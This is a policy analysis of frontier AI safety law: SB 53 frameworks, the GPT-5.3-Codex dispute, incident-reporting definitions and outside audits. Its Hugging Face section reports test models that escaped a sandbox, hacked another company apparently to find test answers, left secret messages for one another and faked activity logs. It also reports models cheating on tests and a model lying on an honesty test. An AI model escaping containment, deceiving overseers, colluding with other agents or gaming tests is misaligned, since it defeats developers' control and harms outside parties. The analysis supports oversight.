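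A developer may redact its published documents where necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

Finally, no frontier developer may make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. Large developers also may not mislead people about whether they follow their frameworks. The ban applies to statements anywhere, including interviews and blog posts. Lawmakers added a late exception for statements that were both made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances.

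### How the law makes a company's own commitments binding

The attorney general can seek a fine when a large developer breaks its own framework, so each safeguard the company promises in it becomes a legal duty. The state gets detailed technical rules without the legislature having to write them, and the company can update them as the technology changes.

It also gives companies a reason to promise less, because vague commitments create hardly any legal risk compared with precise ones. Gallagher argues that Anthropic has already responded to this incentive, because its separate Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 defines risk tiers but attaches no binding safeguards to them.

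Gallagher reports that the policy analyst Dean Ball considers it a strength that SB 53 is not prescriptive, because the technology is changing too fast for policymakers to define the best standards. Gallagher accepts that legislators should not write technical standards, but she does not think the regulated companies should write them either. She points to financial accounting in the United States, where an expert nonprofit board writes the rules and a federal agency oversees the board. No equivalent body exists for AI, so a legislature acting now would have to create one or rely on the companies' own documents for some years.

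The EU reduces this dependence by asking developers for more information and having them send it to a regulator. Under the Code of Practice, a developer's report to the AI Office must describe the model's architecture and justify accepting the remaining risks. SB 53 does not require that justification. However, the public may get only a summary of the report to the AI Office.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a 20-page text from May 2026, is both the company's complete framework under California law and its public summary under the EU Code. People in California and Europe can therefore read the same text, but only the AI Office is entitled to the fuller European version.

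### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public test of SB 53's duty to follow a published framework began five weeks after the law took effect. On February 5, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. It was the first model the company treated as having "High" cybersecurity capability, meaning roughly that it could remove the obstacles to large-scale cyberattacks. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had released the model without safeguards that the *Preparedness Framework* required at that level.

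The argument was about one entry in a table. For a model with High cybersecurity capability, the framework's requirements include safeguards against misalignment for "large-scale internal deployment". These protect against a model that acts against its developer's intentions, for instance by sabotaging research or copying itself out of the company's systems. The entry has no further condition, but the neighbouring column, which explains the risk, describes a model that could get around OpenAI's controls "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction.

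OpenAI read the condition in the risk column as limiting the requirement. Its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), published with the model, says the company had "recently realized" that its wording was ambiguous. According to the card, OpenAI had meant to require the safeguards only for models that also had long-range autonomy, and it had no evidence that this one did. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that an OpenAI spokesperson said the company was confident it had complied. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group that sponsored SB 53, replied that the documents did not look ambiguous to him.

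The text supports the Midas Project's reading, though not decisively. Elsewhere, the framework lists a safeguards report on misalignment as a potential response when a model has both long-range autonomy and High capability in any tracked area. The cybersecurity entry would add little if it also applied only to autonomous models. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post written in April 2025, long before the dispute, also read High cybersecurity capability as triggering the safeguards, but added "probably". In OpenAI's favour, it makes sense to interpret a safeguard in light of the risk it addresses, and that risk depends on autonomy.

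OpenAI's reading did not settle the matter, because the company had no robust tests for long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes, as it acknowledged in the system card. The spokesperson told Nolan that the company's own experts had confirmed the results. OpenAI also treated the two capabilities differently. It classed the model as High in cybersecurity because it could not rule out that the model had reached that level, but for autonomy it took a lack of evidence as enough to conclude that the safeguards were unnecessary. The company was monitoring its staff's use of the model only after the fact, and it conceded that this would not meet the standard for a safeguards report.

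Commercial pressure makes such judgments harder to trust. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, has said that its commitments created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". He did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions as a result. But any company faces the same pressure when it decides for itself whether its model has crossed a threshold that triggers burdensome requirements.

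Good faith would give OpenAI only limited protection, because SB 53's exception for honest and reasonable statements applies to the ban on misleading people, not to the requirement that a company comply with its framework. A court would still have to decide what the framework required, and the statute has no rule for resolving ambiguity in a document the company wrote itself.

No public enforcement action appears to have followed by December 2026. The attorney general's office told Nolan in February that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation, so a confidential one remains possible.

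On May 28, 2026, OpenAI (2026) published the *Frontier Governance Framework* and named it as its framework under California law. OpenAI still uses the *Preparedness Framework*, which it says includes practices that go beyond legal requirements. The new document defines its middle tier of cybersecurity risk in much the same words as the old "High" level, but does not repeat the disputed requirement. Instead, OpenAI promises "appropriate" measures to bring risk to levels it judges acceptable, so a complaint like the one in February would now have no specific sentence to rely on.

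The old framework also commits OpenAI to halt development of a model with "Critical" cybersecurity capability until it has specified adequate safeguards. The new one describes that level almost identically but has no rule about halting. The difference already matters because OpenAI classified its Astra model as Critical on September 1, in *Path to Astra*. If OpenAI broke the promise to halt, the attorney general might have to argue that the promise was a misleading statement about how the company manages risk, and the good-faith exception would apply to that claim.

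Researchers had criticised the older framework too. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* argues that the framework does not ensure any particular safety practice (Coggins, Saeri and colleagues, 2025). One reason to agree is that OpenAI's leaders can reject the recommendations of the internal group that oversees the framework. Even so, the framework's table was specific enough for outsiders to identify a possible breach.

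### Drafting against vague commitments

A company can put an exact threshold in its framework and still leave itself room to argue about which models it covers. In August 2025, before SB 53 took effect, xAI published a rule against deploying any model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later, as Gallagher recounts, it released a coding model that lied 71.9% of the time. xAI said the rule did not apply to a model designed for coding.

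A statute could require more precise thresholds without setting them. For each threshold, a developer's framework would have to state which models it applies to, the test, the safeguard required and when that safeguard must be in place. The statute could also treat a model as over the threshold when the developer cannot rule it out, as OpenAI did for cybersecurity. It could direct courts to interpret unclear commitments against the company that wrote them. A developer that wanted a commitment to mean something different would have to amend the framework before releasing the model, and an explanation in the release documents would not be enough.

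These rules would still let a company set its thresholds very high, choose weak safeguards, or keep a strict voluntary policy alongside a lenient legal one. A legislature could make every published safety policy binding, but companies might then delete their voluntary ones, and the public would lose that information. It seems safer for the statute to set a few minimum commitments, such as testing for each listed catastrophic risk before release, and leave stricter policies voluntary. How well these rules work also depends on whether someone outside the company can check compliance.

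### Trade secrets and security

Publication has risks. A detailed description of how a company guards its model weights could help someone steal them, and an account of how a model could help build weapons could attract people who want to build them. The California Legislature accepted this argument for incident reports and internal-use summaries when it exempted them from public records requests.

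The objection is weaker for the published documents, because the law asks for summaries and developers can describe a weakness without explaining how to exploit it. In the GPT-5.3-Codex system card, OpenAI reported that testers had spent 1,375 hours attacking one of its filters and found six universal jailbreaks, which are techniques that reliably defeat a safeguard. It added that the UK's AI Security Institute had developed one in about ten hours. Readers learn roughly how much effort it takes to beat the filter, but OpenAI did not publish the prompts.

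Trade secrets are also less exposed than the objection implies. SB 53 does not require a company to publish its model's architecture, training data or compute. The EU asks for the architecture, but the developer sends it to the AI Office in confidence. Many of the required disclosures were also already common. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) reports that twelve companies had published frontier safety policies by December 2025.

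The redaction rule is the weaker part of California's design because the company decides what to remove and no official routinely sees the full text. The EU's approach solves that problem but leaves the public dependent on the regulator to notice a breach. The Midas Project could make its complaint only because OpenAI had published both the framework and the system card, which let outsiders compare what the company had promised with what it said it had done. A law could require companies to publish a redacted version and give the full text to a regulator with the power to overrule redactions. That regulator would then hold material that foreign intelligence services want, so it would need strong security and would have to limit access to staff with a specific need, as California already requires for internal-use summaries.

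## Defining which incidents must be reported, and how fast

A developer publishes its framework before anything has gone wrong. It writes an incident report afterwards, and under the state laws the report goes to officials and not to the public. California, New York and Illinois all require frontier developers to report a "critical safety incident", which they define in almost identical words. The term covers four kinds of event:

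1. someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or takes them, and this results in death or bodily injury
2. a catastrophic risk becomes real and causes harm
3. the developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury
4. a frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk, and not during an evaluation designed to elicit this behaviour

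Summaries of SB 53 sometimes add property damage to the first kind of incident, probably because the statute defines the term twice. The definition used for reporting counts only death and bodily injury. The one in the whistleblower section adds "damage to, or loss of, property", but it only helps determine which employees get special protection. If a foreign intelligence service copied a frontier model's weights, the developer would therefore not have to tell California unless the theft led to someone being killed or injured, which might happen months later.

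Lawmakers chose this narrow wording. The San Francisco Public Press reported that California's legislature weakened a provision on hacking so that it applied only where physical harm occurred. New York's first version was broader and also covered any event that gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm", according to the law firm Willkie (2025). Amendments in March 2026 replaced that wording with California's.

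### Deadlines and recipients

California gives developers 15 days to report an incident after discovering it. New York and Illinois give them 72 hours and define the starting point more exactly. In Illinois, the 72 hours start once the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that a critical safety incident has occurred. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* sets the start at that point "or" when the developer determines that an incident has occurred, so a developer could argue that the later one applies. California's wording leaves even more room for delay, since a company can say it has not "discovered" a critical safety incident until it has confirmed every part of the definition.

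If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, all three states require the developer to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

In Europe the deadline depends on the type of harm. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) allows two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment.

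| Regime | Deadline | What starts the clock | Who receives the report | Yearly summary for lawmakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | 15 days | Discovering the incident | Office of Emergency Services | From January 2027 |
| New York | 72 hours | Determining that it occurred, or reasonable belief | New office in the Department of Financial Services | From January 2028 |
| Illinois | 72 hours | Reasonable belief | Emergency management agency and attorney general | By January 2029 |
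| EU Code | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days | Learning that the model was involved | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | None under the Code |

A short deadline is easier to meet if the first report can be brief. On the state reporting forms, the developer gives the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of a model. The developer may amend its report later but does not have to. The EU's Code requires much more. According to the Future of Life Institute's (2025) summary, a report must cover the chain of events, the harm, the people affected, the model's part in it, the root cause and the corrective action. The developer must then send updates every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

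The public sees very little of what developers report. All three states exempt incident reports from their public records laws, and none requires a developer to notify the public or the victim. Agencies may share reports with other parts of government, including federal agencies. The yearly summaries contain anonymised totals and, in New York and Illinois, recommendations. The first California summary could be nearly empty, because there are so few frontier developers and the threshold for reporting is so high.

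Members of the public can also file confidential reports through a portal linked from *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, a web page of California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). The office must review reports from developers but doesn't have to review those from the public.

### The Hugging Face incident

The first serious test of these definitions came in July 2026. On July 16 Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later OpenAI said its own models were responsible.

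OpenAI had been measuring how well the models could hack. It had switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks so that the result would be accurate, and confined the models to a test environment that was supposed to have no internet access. The models got out and broke into Hugging Face, apparently to find the answers to the test, though nobody had told them to attack another company. According to KQED, the attack involved more than 17,000 automated actions within hours, and Hugging Face detected and stopped it days before OpenAI traced it to its own testing.

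In late August, METR and another research group, Redwood Research, published an investigation that OpenAI had permitted. According to a summary by Brandon Pho of the San Francisco news site Mission Local, about 1,200 agents, or running copies of the models, found a shared message board, and 700 of them joined the attack. Agents left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their own activity logs. The investigators could study only the 18 days from June 26 to July 13, although OpenAI acknowledged noticing irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to examine how well the company's safeguards had worked or how well it had responded.

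The day before OpenAI accepted responsibility, it disclosed that another unreleased model had escaped a test environment and posted to GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Anthropic and Meta then made their disclosures, and Google confirmed similar cases in September, according to The Indian Express. Reuters also linked OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May, which the company had not disclosed.

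### Whether OpenAI had to report it

Three of the four categories are easy to rule out. Nobody has reported that OpenAI's model weights were stolen, and no one was hurt. The harm was far below the statute's threshold for a catastrophe. OpenAI did lose control of its models in the ordinary sense, but the third category also requires death or bodily injury.

The answer therefore depends on the fourth category, deception. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, a commentary from the legal research group LawAI, Arnold and Llerena (2026) examined each element of that category and concluded that the answer was "far from clear".

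They first asked whether the models had used deceptive techniques against OpenAI. The models had bypassed restrictions and tried to pass a test with stolen answers, but they might only have been using every available means to solve the task. In July, nobody outside the company knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. The August findings largely settle this question, because an agent that falsifies its own activity log deceives anyone who relies on the log.

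The statute's exception for evaluations covers only those "designed to elicit this behavior", which is narrower than KQED's reading that it excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running. OpenAI's test was meant to elicit hacking inside a closed environment. As far as Arnold and Llerena knew, it was not meant to elicit deception of OpenAI or an attack on a real company, so the exception probably does not apply. An earlier Anthropic case shows where the exception might stop applying. A researcher challenged an early version of the company's Mythos model to break out of an isolated system and send a message back. The test was designed to elicit the breakout, but the model then found its own way to the wider internet, which the researcher had not asked for.

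The hardest element is whether the deception demonstrated a "materially increased catastrophic risk". Arnold and Llerena doubted that it did. Most improvements in a model's capabilities raise the possible damage somewhat, and an incident with no injuries and little financial loss falls far short of mass casualties. But the statute's definition of catastrophic risk lists cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight and models that evade control, and the July incident involved both. Hundreds of agents that coordinate and hide their activity would also make an attack on a hospital or a power grid harder to stop. Given the August findings, there is a reasonable case that OpenAI had to report the incident, but a company's lawyers could still advise in good faith that it did not have to.

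The state sided with the company. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told an Assembly hearing on August 10 that the breach "did not meet the threshold". A spokesperson for the office later told Mission Local that lawmakers had not meant SB 53 to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. Snow testified before METR and Redwood published their findings, and his view does not bind a court or the attorney general, who has opened an investigation. But other developers can infer from it that they probably don't have to report a similar incident. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the hearing, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53 at all.

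Even a mandatory report would have given the state little information, since the state form requires less than OpenAI had already announced voluntarily. Arnold and Llerena list what officials would still have needed to know, including how secure the test environment was, what instructions and incentives the models had, how long OpenAI took to notice the incident, whether there had been earlier warnings, and when it planned to resume testing.

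### Proposals to widen the trigger

Arnold and Llerena's main objection is that, under the law, a company must know that an incident involved deception and increased catastrophic risk before it has to report it. Often only an investigation can establish either. They would require reports of model theft and loss of control even when nobody has been harmed. They would also add events that are unexpected, that reveal advanced capabilities in fields such as biology and hacking, or that show a failure of safety or security. A regulator with the power to investigate would adjust the list by rule as some kinds of event became familiar.

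OpenAI made a narrower proposal in August 2026, to extend SB 53 to models in training and evaluation. The Next Web reported that the company would define a serious incident as conduct that could get past an outside party's security and compromise that party's confidential information. Hugging Face's chief executive had called for mandatory disclosure of such hacks 18 days earlier.

Extending the law to models in training is probably the less important half of this proposal. SB 53's incident definitions are not limited to released models, and the form already has a question about internal use. The extension would close a gap, because a model partway through training may not yet have passed 10^26 operations. But incidents involving a finished, unreleased model escape the reporting duty today mainly because the definitions require physical injury, catastrophic harm or a particular kind of deception.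 OpenAI's new definition would remove that obstacle for attacks on outsiders but not for stolen weights. The table applies each approach to four events, assuming nobody is hurt.

| Event | Current state laws | With OpenAI's amendment | Arnold and Llerena's approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models under test break into another company's confidential data | Unclear | Yes | Yes |
| A thief copies a frontier model's weights | No | No | Yes |
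| A model escapes its test environment but enters no one else's systems | Only if it meets the deception test | Probably not | Yes |
| A model cheats on a test without leaving the test environment | Rarely | No | Only if it reveals something new or a safety failure |

OpenAI also wants developers to monitor these models for serious incidents, and without monitoring a wider definition would achieve less. If the duty to report starts only when a company discovers an incident, the company has a reason not to look. Arnold and Llerena describe the same problem with risk assessments. If the duty to report arises only from an assessment, and the law sets no minimum for assessments, a company has a reason to do fewer of them or to do them badly. A statute could address this by counting the reporting deadline from when a developer with reasonable monitoring would have noticed the incident.

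A bill in Congress would let an agency define which incidents must be reported. PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026) describes the AI Incident Reporting Act, which Representative Nathaniel Moran introduced on June 25, before the Hugging Face breach in July. Developers would have to report dangerous capabilities, security breaches and safety incidents to the Commerce Department within seven days, and the department would pass the most serious ones to congressional leaders within 48 hours. The department would decide which models are covered and set the reporting thresholds after consulting developers and other experts. This makes the definition easy to update, but nobody can yet say whether the bill would cover an event like the July breach.

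California has not changed its definition. OpenAI made its request in the last days of the legislative session, and SB 53 was still unamended in mid-November. On September 18, Governor Newsom instead ordered state agencies to develop new safety plans. The order revived parts of the bill he had vetoed two years before, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The order, N-9-26, asked for recommendations by November 16 on expanded incident reporting (Moses, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, 2026), but the state had not published them by November 17. Changing the definition still requires a bill, and one passed in 2027 would normally take effect in January 2028, unless two-thirds of legislators agreed to treat it as urgent.

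### Early warning and its costs

The case for a wider trigger is that the present one produces information too late. Officials need reports to learn of incidents that only the company knows about, such as a model escaping a test for the third time, whereas they would hear that a model had contributed to 50 deaths even without a report. One developer's near miss can also warn other developers, who run similar tests on similar models.

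Over-reporting is a danger, though. Arnold and Llerena note METR's finding that models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tests. If every such attempt were reportable, developers would send thousands of reports, and an emergency office reviewing them all could miss a serious one. Engineers would also have to fill in forms while still trying to contain an incident.

Reporting rules should sort events by urgency. Arnold and Llerena suggest that during an emergency a developer could send a brief notice, then a full report once the incident is over. Less serious events could go into periodic reports, which could be anonymous and aggregated. California's quarterly summaries of internal-use risk would be suitable for this. The rules could require developers to send a notice within 72 hours whenever a model enters an outside system without permission or someone steals model weights, and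 to count and describe smaller escapes in the quarterly summary.

Fear of liability is harder to remove. A company that reports a break-in by its own model gives the state evidence against itself, and SB 53 lets the emergency office pass the report on. The European Commission says that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* compares this with the EU's rules on data breaches, where a report does not automatically lead to sanctions, but says it remains to be seen whether the principle will hold in practice. SB 53 has no equivalent statement. Adding one would weaken enforcement little, since the attorney general could still prove the underlying facts in other ways.

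Aviation has collected reports of near misses as well as accidents for half a century. In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport near Washington flew into a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly escaped. United warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning other airlines. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started a reporting programme the next year. Pilots were reluctant to report their errors to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which had no power to punish them, began collecting the reports instead.

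NASA removes names from the aviation safety reports it receives before sharing them. If a pilot reports an unintentional violation within ten days, the FAA will generally not impose a penalty. These protections don't cover crimes or accidents, and airlines must notify accident investigators of a crash immediately. NASA has received more than two million reports and uses them to issue safety alerts. Nobody can say how many lives the system has saved, because aircraft, training and air traffic control improved over the same period. But it shows that people will report near misses in large numbers when they trust the recipient, and that a confidential channel for near misses can exist alongside a strict duty to report accidents.

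Frontier AI reporting could copy only part of the aviation programme. Removing names protects pilots because there are hundreds of thousands of them, but only a handful of companies train frontier models, so other developers could often guess which one had filed a report. The aviation programme also protects individuals who admit their own mistakes, whereas the state AI laws place the duty to report on the company. An employee who thinks the company has wrongly failed to report an incident therefore needs a separate right to report it. Waiving penalties makes sense for a pilot's honest mistake, but it would be too lenient for a company that ignored months of warnings.

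A wider reporting trigger would also need a regulator able to assess the reports it received. NASA employs experienced pilots and air traffic controllers to analyse its reports, while California sends AI incident reports to a general emergency office. New York's law at least funds its new office, by charging large frontier developers a proportionate share of the operating costs.

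## Requiring outside audits

Developers write their own safety frameworks, transparency reports and incident reports, and state officials have few ways to check them. Legislatures can require developers to hire outside auditors to check them. Illinois is the first state to require this of frontier developers, and Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the law as part of a wider shift from disclosure to verification.

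An outsider can conduct a compliance audit, which checks whether the company followed certain rules, or a model evaluation, which tests what the model can do and how well its safeguards work. An auditor would ask for the records of any test the company committed to in its framework and would probably catch a developer that had skipped one. But a developer that ran a weak test would pass the audit if its framework didn't require a better one. To discover that the test was weak, someone would have to test the model or at least study the test's design. An evaluator, however, could spend weeks testing a model without learning whether the company protects its weights.

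### How the Illinois audit works

From January 1, 2028, a large frontier developer must hire an independent auditor every year. For a company that first qualifies as large after that date, the duty begins 90 days after it qualifies.

The Illinois Act limits the audit to its section on frameworks, transparency reports, summaries of internal-use risk and misleading statements. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the audit as covering the developer's obligations under the Act generally, which is too broad. The auditor doesn't have to check compliance with the duties to report critical safety incidents and protect whistleblowers, which are in other sections. But the auditor does have to check whether the company follows its own procedures for identifying incidents, because those belong in the framework.

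The developer chooses and pays the auditor. The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety, so an accounting firm could qualify by bringing in specialists. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor's report must disclose any conflicts of interest among the audit staff. The Act does not limit how many years the same firm can serve, stop the developer's former employees from auditing it, or require the state to approve the auditor.

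Auditors get access to all materials they reasonably need, including unredacted versions of published documents. To protect trade secrets and security, the developer may require them to work on its premises and restrict note-taking and copying. These limits are understandable when the material could help someone steal a model, but they can make it hard for auditors to keep evidence for their findings.

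The auditor's signed report must contain:

- whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the section
- any material deviations, the reasons for them and recommended improvements
- a detailed assessment of internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible have enough authority
- the people who carried out the audit, their conflicts of interest and how the auditor manages them
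- the methods and the kinds of information the auditor reviewed

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a high-level summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state emergency agency and the attorney general. The developer makes the redactions, on the same grounds as for its other documents. It must keep the full report for as long as the model is in use plus five years, but the two state offices are entitled only to a redacted version, even on request. The Act exempts unredacted audit reports the state holds from public records requests, so legislators apparently expected officials to see some of them. The attorney general might have to open an investigation to get an unredacted report.

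The Act also sets no deadline for the auditor to finish. The 30 days start when the developer receives the report, so the first published audit could come well after January 2028.

A developer that fails to get the audit faces a penalty of up to $1 million, or up to $3 million for a later violation. A critical report brings no automatic penalty, though the attorney general could use it as evidence that the company broke its own framework. Such an audit would have helped in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, in which OpenAI and a watchdog group read the same safeguard requirement differently. An independent auditor would have had to decide whether OpenAI had deviated from its framework and, if so, record the company's reasons. A court could still have disagreed with the auditor, but OpenAI would not have been the only party with access to the evidence.

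### Testing the model itself

Developers that sign the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice agree to have qualified independent evaluators test new models for severe risks, in addition to their own testing. A developer can skip the outside testing if the new model is at least as safe as one that has already undergone it, or if the developer searched early for a qualified evaluator and found none. The AI Office receives any reports the evaluators produce.

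Two American proposals would have outsiders judge more than compliance. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), an analysis of a bill on independent assessors, describes both. Under the federal draft by Representatives Obernolte and Trahan, a federal centre would license auditors, and large developers would have to hire one twice a year. The auditor would check compliance and judge whether the developer's framework and safeguards were adequate. Developers would have to give auditors access to staff and unredacted documents. The centre would receive the results and could refer cases to the US attorney general.

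Anthropic proposed in June 2026 that evaluators should get access to a developer's most capable models and its unredacted risk report. They would publish a review stating whether they disagreed with the company's main claims and whether its redactions were justified. This would address a weakness of the Illinois law, which doesn't require the auditor to give an opinion on what the company removes from the public copy. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further and argued that the government should block or reverse the release of models that fail high safety standards. An evaluation that could stop a release would be closer to a licence than to an audit, and it would need an agreed measure of failure.

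Illinois has also made it harder for a weaker federal law to replace its audit requirement. All three states have a procedure for accepting compliance with a federal regime in place of parts of their own law, but Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) points out that only Illinois requires the federal regime to include independent audits.

### California's rules for auditors

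An earlier version of California's SB 53 would have required large developers to hire an auditor every year and send the results to the attorney general, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. In 2026 the state instead began to regulate auditors. CIO Dive reported that on September 9 Governor Newsom signed AB 1405, which sets rules for AI auditors, and SB 813, which provides for state-designated assessors.

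From January 1, 2029, AB 1405 requires anyone who sells or carries out a covered AI audit to register first with California's Government Operations Agency. A covered audit is one that assesses the controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with state law. The final text, in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), forbids auditors to review their own work or to take on a client if a financial or other relationship would impair their independence. A firm can't assign someone to audit a company where that person had a relevant job in the previous 12 months. Individual auditors may not seek or accept a job with the client during the audit. An earlier draft would also have barred them from taking one for a year afterwards.

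AB 1405 requires the auditor to report any part of the agreed scope it did not assess and any material gaps in its evidence or access. This would be useful in the Illinois rules too, because a reader could otherwise mistake a restricted review for a clean result. But AB 1405 requires the auditor to give the report only to the client. To register, auditors must list their certifications and describe their procedures, but the state does not test their competence. It publishes this information with a notice that it does not endorse them. The agency can remove an auditor that breaks the rules and refer the case to the attorney general.

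SB 813 sets a higher standard for auditors that want state recognition. By January 1, 2028, the same agency must develop criteria for designating expert auditors as "independent verification organizations" and procedures for suspending them. Legislators dropped an earlier plan for a commission that would write safety standards itself. Under the signed text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), no company has to hire a designated organization. Sen. Jerry McNerney's office also calls the system voluntary in its announcement, *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*.

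Companies may still want an audit for legal reasons. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, SB 813 makes an audit to a recognised standard relevant but not conclusive evidence. This gives companies a reason to get audited, but also to pick a lenient auditor, so the value of the audits depends largely on how strictly the agency applies its criteria.

| Rule | What the outsider checks | Is it compulsory? | Who receives the result |
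|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois, SB 315 | Whether the company followed its framework and disclosure duties | Yes, yearly from 2028 | The public and two state offices, with redactions |
| EU Code of Practice | What the model can do and how well its safeguards work | For signatories, with exceptions | The AI Office |
| Federal draft | Compliance, and whether the framework is adequate | Yes, twice a year | A federal centre |
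| California, SB 813 | The risks of an AI system or model | No | No rule on individual results |

### New York City's law on hiring tools

The best-studied AI audit requirement is New York City's Local Law 144, which forbids employers to use an automated tool to screen job candidates unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates. The city has enforced the law since July 5, 2023, according to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*.

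The audit compares how often the tool selects people of each sex and each racial or ethnic group. If it selects 50% of men and 35% of women, the impact ratio for women is 35 ÷ 50, or 0.7. Under a federal rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.8 is a sign of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.7 and keep using the tool without violating it.

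*Null Compliance* (2024) reports that 155 students posing as job seekers checked 391 employers for evidence of compliance about five months after enforcement began. They found 18 published audits (about 5%) and 13 notices to candidates (about 3%). Gerchick and colleagues (2025) later collected every audit report they could find as of early November 2024. The 44 reports covered only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies.

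These figures do not show that the other employers broke the law. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. One employer may therefore need an audit while another using identical software does not. Each employer decides for itself whether the law covers its tool, and outsiders can't see how it uses the score. An employer without a published audit might have no such tool, might have decided that its tool was exempt, or might be hiding a bad result. *Null Compliance* uses its title phrase for this situation, in which researchers can count the employers that comply but not those that don't.

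Employers also had a reason not to publish their audits. The maximum penalty is $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, while a published audit showing bias could help someone win a much larger discrimination case. Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8. The tools may have been fair, or employers with worse results may not have published them, so nobody can tell from the audits whether the law has reduced discrimination.

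In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of how New York City had enforced its AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025. The city relied mainly on complaints, but 75% of the Comptroller's test calls to its 311 hotline never reached the responsible department, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The hotline told one caller to complain to the employer. The department had found one problem when it reviewed the published audits of 32 companies, but the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations when they reviewed the same companies, including some about an auditor's independence.

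All 32 companies had published something, so the review missed employers that had published nothing. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, write that the department can investigate without a complaint under the law but rarely does. *Null Compliance* had concluded that the department lacked this power. A statute should state the power expressly so that an agency can't doubt that it has it.

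The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and had limited resources. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and another in part. It promised to route complaints properly, monitor whether employers renew their audits each year, and consult the city's technology office. But it declined to look for violators without a complaint, to study why complaints were so rare, or to investigate all 17 potential violations. Even if the department keeps its promises, an employer that publishes nothing will probably escape notice unless a candidate complains, and few candidates know how an employer used their score.

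### Who decides, who pays and who reads the result

Illinois mostly avoids New York City's coverage problem because its audit duty depends on computing power and revenue, not on how a company uses its model. The state will also publish a list of the large developers that file disclosure statements, so anyone can compare it with the published audits and see which are missing. But much of what the auditor checks comes from a framework the developer writes, so an audit requirement works best alongside minimum commitments that the company can't weaken.

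Paying auditors is a harder problem because they depend on the company for next year's contract. Illinois forbids fees that depend on the result, but a developer can still replace an auditor it finds too strict. Independence rules also need someone to enforce them, as the New York findings suggest. Anthropic mentions government or pooled funding for evaluators in its proposal. Illinois already charges large developers part of the cost of administering the Act, so legislators could add audit fees to that charge and let the state choose the auditor. The state would then need staff who can judge whether an auditor is good.

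New York City's audits were meant mainly for job seekers, but each employer posted its own, the city kept no central collection, and the federal agency that handles discrimination cases did not routinely receive them. Illinois does better by sending every report to two offices that can act on it, though it should send them the unredacted text. The auditor's staff may be unable to tell officials what was redacted, because confidentiality terms bind them and the Act's whistleblower section is written for developers' employees.

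### Whether there are enough auditors

Business groups argue that a legislature shouldn't require audits before a profession exists to carry them out. In a letter opposing AB 1405, the California Chamber of Commerce and three technology trade associations called the supply of AI auditors "virtually non-existent". They said the field lacked standard procedures, rules of professional conduct and the resources for complex audits. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection took the letter as a sign that the main obstacle to audit laws was the lack of rules on who may audit and how.

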